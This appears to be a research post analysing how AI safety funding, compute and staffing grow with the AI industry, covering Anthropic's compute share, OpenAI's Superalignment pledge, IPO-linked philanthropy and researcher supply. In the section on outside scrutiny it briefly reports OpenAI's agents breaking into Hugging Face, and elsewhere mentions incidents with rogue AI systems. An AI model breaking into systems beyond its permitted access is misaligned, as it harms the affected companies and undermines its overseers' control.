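Frontier developers spend most of their money on chips, so counts of people and papers leave out most of the resources a company could give to safety. The best direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026.

### What the 6% includes

Anthropic considers its 6% estimate conservative. According to IT之家, the company left out all work that improves both capability and safety, along with the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. The first exclusion could be large. If 20% of R&D compute went to mixed projects, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, counting half of that as safety would raise the share from 6% to 16%.

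The percentage is a share of R&D compute only, which excludes salaries and the compute used to serve customers. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If R&D made up exactly 73% of a company's compute, 6% of its R&D compute would be 4.4% of its total compute.

Two news outlets disagree about what a second figure from the same week measures. IT之家 reports that safety got about 12% of the compute used for AI R&D done by AI. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research of all kinds used 12% of Anthropic's total R&D compute. If IT之家 is right, safety research gets twice its usual share of the compute used by AI agents, so it relies on them more heavily than capability research does. That would support the view that AI systems will do much of the safety work, but I wouldn't rely much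 on a figure that the two outlets interpret so differently.

A single week also can't show a trend. As Gan notes, Anthropic's stock market filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Suppose R&D has 100 units of compute, including 6 for safety, and the company moves 20 more units from customers to a big training run. Safety's share of R&D compute falls from 6% to 5%, even though safety projects still have 6 units, and it recovers when the run ends. According to Wheatley, Anthropic tracks the division of compute partly to see how it changes over time, but the public will need a second measurement by the same method to see any change. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

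Anthropic's safety share is difficult to compare with its rivals'. Epoch AI's breakdowns of company spending don't cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The comparison is even harder for Google and Meta because their AI researchers work inside companies that also run a search engine and social networks. Even if other developers published a safety share, they might classify mixed work differently from Anthropic.

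Companies could also cheat when they report their compute. Lifland thinks auditors would have to confirm both that a company uses its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute. A developer that uses 6% of its compute for safety could report 11% by leaving out half its capability compute.

### What Anthropic can afford

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with US regulators on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and the filing has made its finances much easier to judge. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. A shortage of cash therefore doesn't explain why safety gets 6% of R&D compute. Anthropic will need the money, though, because it has committed to about $800 billion of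 compute, six times the cash it holds.

Chips are the tighter constraint. Gan reports from the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded Anthropic's supply, so a chip that runs a safety experiment could instead have served a paying customer or trained a better model. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. A company that believes this has a strong reason to give new chips to capability research.

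If 4.4% of the $800 billion went to safety, that would be $35 billion over the life of the contracts. Anthropic's current safety compute costs at most about $2.4 billion a year, so keeping the share constant could greatly increase safety spending. The contracts don't guarantee that the share will stay constant, since Anthropic can use the chips as it likes.

Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look as normal as possible. That seems plausible for a document aimed at investors. When Anthropic writes for governments and the public, as it did in September, it has a reason to make safety look like a priority instead.

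### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to its new "Superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Leike. This is the best-known promise of compute for safety. The pledge covered four years but did not make clear how much the team should get each year.

The arrangement lasted less than a year. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The report cited about half a dozen people who knew the team's work.

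OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment research but left for Anthropic that August. OpenAI's board also created a Safety and Security Committee to advise on major safety decisions. Such a committee can recommend delaying a model but doesn't do research. When safety researchers are spread across other groups, outsiders have no single budget to compare with what a company promised.

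The pledge would have become a small share of OpenAI's compute even if the company had kept it. Imagine that a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and three times as much in each later year. A pledge of 20% of the original compute could mean 20 units in every year, or 20 unit-years spread over the four years, which is 5 units a year:

| Year | Total compute | Share if safety gets 20 units a year | Share if safety gets 5 units a year |
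|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

A promise of 20% of each year's compute would have given safety 800 units over the four years. The actual wording gives it 80 units on the more generous reading and 20 on the less generous one, and on both readings the amount doesn't grow with total compute (an elasticity of zero).

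OpenAI's compute could realistically triple each year. Epoch AI estimates that the company used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. Growth could slow once the top developers use most of the world's chips and have to wait for factories to make more. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute that made up 20% of a company's total in the first year would still shrink to 1.3% by the fourth.

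This episode is evidence that a company won't necessarily fund safety generously just because it is getting richer. OpenAI's compute was growing quickly and its leaders had publicly promised a specific amount, yet the team reportedly struggled to get chips. The episode doesn't show that OpenAI's total safety effort fell. Parmy Olson's estimate of around 200 safety staff there in March 2026 suggests that plenty of the work continued after the team ended, though her count may include people who mainly make products safer to sell.

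### Counting what the companies publish

Publications go back further than Anthropic's compute figure and cover more companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The researcher used Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The researcher then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

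The share of publications about safety had risen at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but had fallen at Anthropic. The researcher thought that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging only recent publications might rank it level with OpenAI. The researcher also thought OpenAI's increase looked like a rational response to more powerful models, which would be a case of safety work growing automatically with capability.

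The evidence for a decline at Anthropic is weaker than it looks. The count used the company's main research page and missed many posts on its separate alignment blog, including work on how models can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data. If half of the 86 posts counted were about safety, adding 15 missing safety posts would raise the share from 50% to 57%. Many of the missing posts are recent, so including them would most affect the end of the curve, where the decline appears. The 90% confidence intervals for the three companies also overlap or nearly overlap. Anthropic may also have kept the share of its work devoted to safety constant while its product teams began to publish more.

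Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research that has little to do with chatbots, and it can publish that work without helping competitors. Those papers lower safety's share of its publications but are weak evidence of how it divides the work on its most powerful models. Its publication index also lists ordinary research papers, whereas OpenAI seems to reserve its blog for work it considers important.

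Even a perfect count of publications would be a weak guide to spending. Company blogs, like conference papers, leave out most of the capability research that would help a rival, and projects differ enormously in cost. If a company spent $990 million training a model and $1 million on each of ten safety projects, then published one post about the model and one about each safety project, safety would account for 91% of its posts but 1% of its spending.

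### The distance from 6% to a third

In the 2024 proposal that Gan cites, Bengio and co-authors ask companies to spend at least a third of their AI R&D money on safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the proposal covers whole budgets, including salaries, and ethical use is a broader category than safety research.

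Counting salaries as well as compute is unlikely to bring safety's share of a company's R&D budget up to a third. Suppose compute makes up 80% of the budget and staff the other 20%. If safety gets 6% of the compute, that is 4.8% of the budget. Even if all the staff worked on safety, its share would reach only 24.8%. If a fifth of the staff did, which is more realistic, safety would need about 37% of the compute to reach a third of the budget.

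The hypothetical company in Dean and Larsen's standard form gives 4% of its total compute to safety, which can also be read as 6% of its R&D compute. It gives 64% of the total to capability research and 19% to customers, and leaves 7% idle. For safety to reach a third of R&D compute without cutting capability research, its share of the total would have to rise by 28 percentage points, to 32%. Taking all the compute that serves customers and all the idle compute would free only 26 percentage points.

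The company could instead divide its existing R&D compute differently, which would cut capability research from 64% to about 45% of the total. If the speed of capability research varies with the square root of its compute, as Gan assumes, the cut would slow that research by about 16%. Dean and Larsen go much further, because they want to slow AI development. In their example budget, capability research gets 19%, other R&D gets 11%, and customers get 51%. Safety then has 37% of R&D compute, mostly because capability research has shrunk.

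Gan's model also compares the two sources of extra safety compute. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models. In the baseline case, a regulator lets customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. Using that allowance for safety research, with more of it used early on, cuts the assumed probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point.

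The best source of compute for safety changes when capability research already dominates a company's compute. If research has 50% of the compute, losing five percentage points slows it by about 5%, but if it has 73%, the same loss slows it by only 3.5%. Gan finds that above a research share of about 64%, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that the research will eventually free. The developer whose accounts put at least 73% of compute spending outside paying customers is past that point. Gan's result concerns what is best for customers and safety together. The company also has to worry about its rivals, who would welcome even a 3.5% slowdown.

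### A smaller share of a larger budget

A falling safety share doesn't necessarily mean that safety researchers have less to work with. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that a developer spends $10 billion on R&D compute this year and gives 6% of it to safety. Next year its R&D compute budget quadruples, and the safety share halves:

| | This year | Next year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All R&D compute | $10 billion | $40 billion | 4 times |
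| Safety share | 6% | 3% | half |
| Safety compute | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion | 2 times |
| All other R&D compute | $9.4 billion | $38.8 billion | 4.1 times |

The elasticity here is 0.5 (ln 2 ÷ ln 4). If the company's safety staff grew by 40% in the same year, each staff member would have about 43% more compute, a noticeable difference for a team that had been short of chips. Someone who saw only the two percentages might think the company was cutting back on safety.

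How much the extra money helps depends on the research. If a team studies a small model that costs the same to run each year, $1.2 billion buys twice as many experiments as $0.6 billion did. If the team needs to test each new frontier model, and those experiments have become four times as expensive, it can run only half as many as before, even with twice the budget.

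## Safety funding from AI fortunes and governments

Philanthropists fund much of the AI safety work done outside companies, and several of the biggest donors have owned shares in AI developers. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and long-standing safety donor. When AI companies become more valuable, these people have more to give, and nobody has to persuade them that AI is dangerous. This is the most direct way for the industry's growth to increase safety funding automatically, and since Anthropic went public in November 2026, the sums could be enormous.

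### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. Less than a month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had valued the same pledge at the latest private share price. The pledge is a fixed fraction of their shares, so its value rises and falls in proportion to the share price.

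There are two other sources, as Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, explains. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. It also matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, adding three for each one from longer-serving staff and one for each one from newer staff. About half the staff take part. Here is what everything was worth on 23 November, when the shares closed at $87.64:

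| Source | Value | When charities could get the money |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $118 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 at the earliest the founders choose |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Company match for employees | $49 billion | After employees donate |
| Employees' own pledges | $21 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |

The fund could grow faster than the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for each 50% rise in value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offering price. If the board did so at $124.50 a share, the fund's stake would rise from 5% to 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, making the fund worth 2.1 times its starting value. The elasticity of the fund's value with respect to the company's would be about 1.8 (ln 2.1 ÷ ln 1.5).

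But Anthropic's filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients. Employees may also put their shares in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity. When Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund, it did not say who would run it or who would benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

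### How much of the money is for AI safety

Anthropic's existing commitments are much smaller, and most have little to do with safety. The company has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million, or 9% of the $440 million total, to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Employees may donate differently, since many joined Anthropic because of its concern with safety, but charities working on global health and animal welfare are also hoping for their money.

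The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, also has many priorities. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) cites a September report that the foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. In June the foundation said it was finalising over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November it hadn't published a list of those grants.

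Coefficient Giving is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026 and another $1 billion to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Reid (2026) announced much more for global health, including $2 billion for malaria, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. Coefficient made these commitments partly because it expects other donors to arrive soon and wants to fund the best opportunities first. Expected donations from AI fortunes therefore seem to be raising spending on malaria already, though most owners of those fortunes cannot yet sell their shares.

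*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, and his estimate covers giving to every cause. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so the increase would be about 6%. If 5% of the new money went to AI safety, that would be about $2 billion a year, slightly more than all the AI safety grants expected in 2026.

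### The growth of AI safety grants

Funding from the funders on Manifund's list adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals include some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. Hazell (2026), a former Coefficient grantmaker, gives a rougher but consistent estimate in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* of hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and over a billion in 2026.

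For earlier years, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated what organisations spent on reducing the risk from superintelligent AI:

| Year | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.3 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million |
| 2025 | $570 million |
| 2026 (expected) | $1,850 million |

The early figures include safety teams at companies, while the later ones cover only grants, so philanthropy probably grew faster than the table shows. Even so, the total grew by about 64% a year between 2016 and 2025, and it should more than triple in 2026. Compared with compute spending that quadruples every year, the 2026 increase gives an elasticity of about 0.85. The elasticity for safety staff was only 0.1 to 0.24, so safety funding is keeping up with the industry much better than safety staffing is.

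The 2026 total may be too high, though. Coefficient's $1 billion includes work on other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics. By the start of November, its public database and announcements showed about $530 million in relevant grants for 2026. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. Using $530 million for Coefficient and leaving out the OpenAI Foundation gives a total of $1.13 billion, twice the 2025 figure, and an elasticity of 0.5.

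It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from AI wealth. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. One fairly recent donor is the German technology investor Jan Beckers, whose foundation has supported AI safety groups since 2023. In September 2026, Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years.

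Someone can own AI shares during a boom and go on giving about the same amount, as Tallinn's donations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund show. The fund, which Tallinn finances, gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, while the AI industry grew several times over. Its total rose to $64 million in 2026 only because Moskovitz joined as a second donor; Tallinn's part was $34 million. Tallinn's total giving probably did rise in 2026, because Tallinn has also promised money through other channels, including $10 million for a new fund called Lightcone Commons.

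Coefficient's increase looks more like a response to danger. It has shortened its investigations, and most grants now need approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Such a response still counts as automatic growth, but Coefficient could respond quickly only because its donors had deliberately spent a decade building an organisation that knew whom to fund.

Even willing donors need somebody to find and check projects. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this full time for AI safety. If they had to allocate $1.85 billion a year, each would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million. Hazell regularly saw promising proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them, and thinks donors would give more if there were more grantmakers. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, says of AI philanthropy generally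 in ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that turning wealth into useful grants is "not an automatic step". Whether grantees can then hire enough good researchers is a separate problem.

### If AI shares crash

Funding tied to share prices can fall as well as rise. In Anthropic's first three days on the stock market, the combined value of the public benefit fund, employees' pledges and company match fell by $12 billion from an early estimate. That drop is more than six times the AI safety grants expected in 2026.

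In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely frontier developers are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so the field's older donors might have to cut back at the same time as its new ones.

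If the share price fell 80% from the offering price, the founders' pledge would still be worth $22 billion, twelve times the grants expected in 2026. A crash would therefore not necessarily leave the field with less money than it has now. The more immediate danger is to organisations that hire in 2027 because they expect funding to keep growing.

Another commenter replied that safety funding may be worth much less in a world where AI has crashed. If developers can no longer afford bigger models, capability will advance more slowly, and the need for safety work will grow more slowly too. This is a good reply to the worry about a general collapse in AI investment, but it works less well if only one company collapses. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor's model. A price war could also destroy Anthropic's profits while making powerful AI cheaper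 and more common. In both cases, safety work would lose its donors while the danger stayed as great as before.

Once the rules allow, donors can protect themselves by selling their AI shares and buying other assets. But their fortunes will then no longer grow automatically with the value of AI companies, even if that value later quadruples.

### Who pays for outside scrutiny

Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood depends on funding from Coefficient, which recently gave it more than $70 million over two years. If most of Coefficient's future donors owe their wealth to AI shares, a fall in share prices could leave fewer people to investigate the next incident.

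Donors' financial interests could influence safety work even if share prices hold up. An Anthropic employee with millions of dollars in unsold shares might hesitate to fund a group that wants to stop Anthropic from training its next model. Even without any threat from donors, groups that need money can guess what their donors would dislike and avoid it.

Some funders have tried to remove this conflict. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit from it, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Coefficient also invests in AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so it has no financial stake in the policies it funds. Astralis, a foundation that pools money from over a dozen donors, refuses money from the major AI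 companies and their employees. It expects to provide about $100 million in 2026, which is enough to employ many critics but only about a twentieth of the total.

### Safety money in the 2026 elections

People from AI companies sometimes fund causes that don't suit their employers. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 US elections by mid-October. The donors included researchers at OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, had helped finance a group opposed to most AI regulation. Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff revolted.

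That group, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from its backers, and many people expected it to dominate the campaign. It had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October and had received no donations in the previous quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. They attribute its trouble partly to recent incidents with rogue AI systems and to voters who want regulation.

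Industry money may have prompted some of the safety funding. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, began donating after seeing how much Leading the Future had raised, because he didn't want politicians to be afraid of discussing AI. A bigger industry can thus create its own opposition. But Eliosoff was already active in effective altruism, so the industry's money motivated a donor who was already sympathetic.

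### Government institutes

Government funding has grown in steps that follow political decisions. In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, nearly four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in all of 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. That month, the United States announced its own institute within the federal agency that sets technical standards, but Congress provided no more than $10 million for it in 2024.

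The two governments were reacting to the same technology, so the tenfold difference must come mostly from politics. Politics also changed the institutes' purpose. Both lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025, when the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two institutes and the European AI Office together had about 135 safety staff in 2025, by McAleese's count.

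Government funding also doesn't grow automatically with the industry. To keep up with compute spending that quadruples each year, a programme that cost £100 million in its first year would need £1.6 billion in its third. Ministers would have to justify every increase over spending more on hospitals and schools, whereas a shareholder's wealth grows without anyone's approval.

The UK supplements its public funding with support from companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of its institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. These arrangements let public research grow with the industry, but they also make it partly dependent on the companies it is supposed to check.

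## Whether more money produces more qualified safety researchers

Philanthropic grants for AI safety should at least double in 2026, but the number of people able to do the research may not. If employers compete for a fixed group of researchers, extra money only raises those researchers' pay. The split of a bigger budget between more research and higher salaries depends on the elasticity of researcher supply, which is the percentage by which the number of qualified researchers rises when pay rises by 1%.

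### What a doubled budget buys

The economist Paul Romer pointed out that governments often confuse spending on research with the amount of research. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, starts from a simple identity:

spending on researchers = number of researchers × average pay

Call the elasticity η. If pay rises by a factor p, the number of researchers rises by p^η, so total spending rises by p^(1+η). When spending doubles, pay therefore rises by a factor of 2^(1÷(1+η)), and the number of researchers by 2^(η÷(1+η)):

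| Elasticity of researcher supply | Rise in pay | Rise in staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |

In the first row, donors pay twice as much for the same people. Even with an elasticity of 2, doubling the budget falls well short of doubling the staff.

Research money also buys equipment and computing. Romer thought this made little difference in ordinary science, since equipment was only 5 to 7% of university research spending. In AI safety, computing costs about as much as the people. Fellows in Anthropic's four-month research programme receive $3,850 a week and roughly $15,000 a month for compute and other research expenses, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Over the whole programme, that is about $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in expenses. A safety group that can't find more staff can still pay for more experiments,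 or for more AI agents to run them.

### Evidence from earlier research booms

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US survey data on scientists' pay with changes in federal research spending. Pay rose significantly when spending did, particularly in fields related to defence. Earlier studies had counted the higher pay as extra research, so Goolsbee thought they might have overestimated the effect of research policy by 30 to 50%.

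Romer cites Goolsbee's figures for the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP. The increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If total spending on physicists had also risen by 11%, employers would have got about 4.5% more physicists, a supply elasticity of 0.7. The same calculation gives 1.1 for aeronautical engineers. Both elasticities are probably too high, because federal money was only part of what employers spent on these people.

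Differences between occupations make it more likely that defence spending caused the pay rise. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. Electrical engineers' pay did rise, so computer manufacturers without federal contracts could afford less research of their own.

Romer blamed universities for much of the slow response. More American students planned to take science degrees than finished them, and science departments graded harshly. In a sample of selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or B, compared with 85% in English. Foreign students responded much more strongly when places opened. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering PhDs that US universities awarded each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for American citizens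 and from 4,500 to 9,000 for foreigners. Romer therefore wanted the government to pay for training as well as for research jobs.

A later boom shows what can happen when junior scientists do respond to new funding. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen studied the episode in 2009 and found mixed results. Medical research expanded quickly and employers hired many young scientists, often on salaries that depended on winning further grants. When the growth stopped in 2003, more applicants were competing for limited grants and jobs, and success rates fell.

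Slow training makes such cycles more likely. Freeman and Salzman describe a "cobweb" model of the labour market for engineers, in which high pay attracts students who need years to qualify. By the time they graduate, demand may have fallen. The supply of researchers can therefore look almost fixed a year after a budget increase and be too large a decade later. AI safety could face the same problem if AI shares crashed just after a large intake of new researchers.

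### Many applicants, few places

Junior safety researchers take much less time to train than biologists. MATS, the largest AI safety research fellowship, pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor for about three months. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. Mentors had ranked another 63 applicants, who went on a waiting list. With more money and mentoring time, MATS could have made 50% more offers by accepting everyone on that list.

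The number of applications has grown unevenly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 applications for the cohort two years earlier, then 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 for the cohorts that followed. In an older comment, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the acceptance rate at about 15% and said that many rejected applicants were already very proficient researchers or engineers. Programmes probably also turn away people who would have done well, since MATS (2026) found that application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

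Other programmes are at least as selective. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate in 2026. That is about twice McAleese's estimate of the field's staff in 2025. Some people may complete more than one fellowship, and many fellows won't want or get a safety job. Even so, a shortage of interested beginners is probably not what limits the field.

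MATS says that 75% of the fellows who finished its programme before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts of Anthropic's programme received a full-time offer from the company.

These figures overstate how many researchers the programmes create, because selective programmes admit people who might have found safety jobs anyway. When MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2025, 32 said it had improved their research or technical skills and 30 said it had strengthened their résumés. A stronger résumé helps one applicant beat another but doesn't necessarily add to the total supply of researchers, though it can bring in someone employers would otherwise have overlooked.

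Applications could keep rising as AI becomes more prominent, even if nobody campaigns for more applicants. The number of training places is less likely to grow automatically. MATS gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, so philanthropists are funding training roughly as Romer wanted governments to. Anthropic's programme is a partial exception, because the company pays for it and recruits from it.

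### The shortage of people who can lead

Finishing a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 open jobs at eight safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6% (about four jobs) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and leaves out frontier developers and jobs filled through personal contacts, but employers describe the same problem. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that they struggled most to find people who could own and lead work independently.

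The shortage of leaders also limits how many juniors an organisation can hire. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving manager who uses the name lukeprog, says that the foundation routinely hires fewer people than it plans to. It had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. Replying to comments, lukeprog said that recent graduates had done well there, but that the foundation could take on only so many without more experienced managers.

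Some readers doubted the shortage. The blogger Scott Alexander complained that organisations plead for staff and then reject thousands of very smart applicants. Another commenter said that recruiters blame rejections on a lack of money, which is strange in a field that is supposedly short of people rather than money. Both complaints could be fair. A fellowship may lack the money and mentors to take another beginner, while another organisation can't find a research director at any salary it has tried. Organisations may also be too picky, but if the shortage is of experienced managers, relaxing the standards for beginners won't help much.

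In a simple model with invented numbers, a field has 100 research leads, each able to supervise four juniors, and a junior needs five years to become a lead. More money can fill all 400 junior posts within months, but the field then can't grow until year five, however fast budgets rise. If a quarter of the juniors then become leads, the field will have doubled in five years, growing 15% a year. The real field has probably grown faster, so leads may be arriving from elsewhere, or juniors may become leads sooner than the model assumes.

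Some people learn to lead quickly. According to Kidd, about 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations or teams. Two of these, Apollo Research and Timaeus, were founded in 2023, two years after MATS began. MATS also planned a residency of one to two years, which would give people longer to learn than a three-month fellowship. I still expect the supply of leads to respond slowly to pay, because a high salary can't quickly give someone five years of experience. In the short run, higher pay mostly moves experienced people between safety organisations.

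### Competition from capability teams

Safety organisations also compete for staff with capability research teams, which want many of the same skills. Suppose the number of safety researchers depends on how their pay compares with pay on capability teams, with an elasticity of 2. If safety budgets double and capability pay stays the same, safety staff grows by 59%, as in the table. If capability pay also rises by half, safety staff grows by only 21%. If capability pay doubles, safety pay has to double to keep up, so the extra money buys no additional staff, whatever the elasticity.

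Goolsbee's crowding-out effect applies here, with AI companies rather than the government bidding up researchers' salaries. The boom that enriches donors also raises these salaries, so some of the automatic growth in safety funding could go to higher pay instead of more researchers.

The model assumes that people care only about relative pay, and many safety researchers clearly don't. MATS offers a $19,200 stipend for its summer programme, about $1,600 a week, plus free housing and food. Anthropic pays its fellows more than twice as much in cash, yet MATS turns away about 94% of its applicants. But fellows have to earn a living for decades after the programme ends, and an experienced researcher with a family may be less willing to give up a large salary.

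Training programmes can also supply people for both safety and capabilities work. Anthropic set up its fellowship for AI safety research, but USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks in machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning, both of which are useful for building more capable models. A count of new safety researchers should therefore not include everyone who finishes such a programme.

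### How easily machine-learning researchers can switch

A small field can grow quickly by recruiting from a large one. Suppose there are 100,000 machine-learning researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a 10% rise in safety pay leads 0.2% of the larger group to switch, the safety field gains 200 people and grows by 20%, an elasticity of about 2. The NIH couldn't expand this way as easily because it already funded much of the field it would have had to recruit from.

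Scientists don't change topics readily, though. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH data to measure how scientists responded to funding for particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction required a lot of money. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the cost of a qualitatively small change as a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

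Switching to safety research is probably easier in machine learning. A researcher who moves from making models faster to studying how they deceive people can keep the same programming tools and chips, and often the same models. Anthropic's fellowship requires strong Python programming but no PhD, publications or earlier machine-learning experience. The surge of safety papers from outside the established safety community also suggests that switching is fairly easy.

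The newcomers have mostly chosen topics close to ordinary machine learning, such as interpretability, as Myers's results suggest they would. General enthusiasm for AI may therefore provide plenty of interpretability researchers at little cost, while a funder who wants more work on AI control has to pay people to change direction. Paying them may still be good value, because Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, possibly by enough to outweigh the extra cost.

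## Whether company safety work has shifted toward near-term product safety

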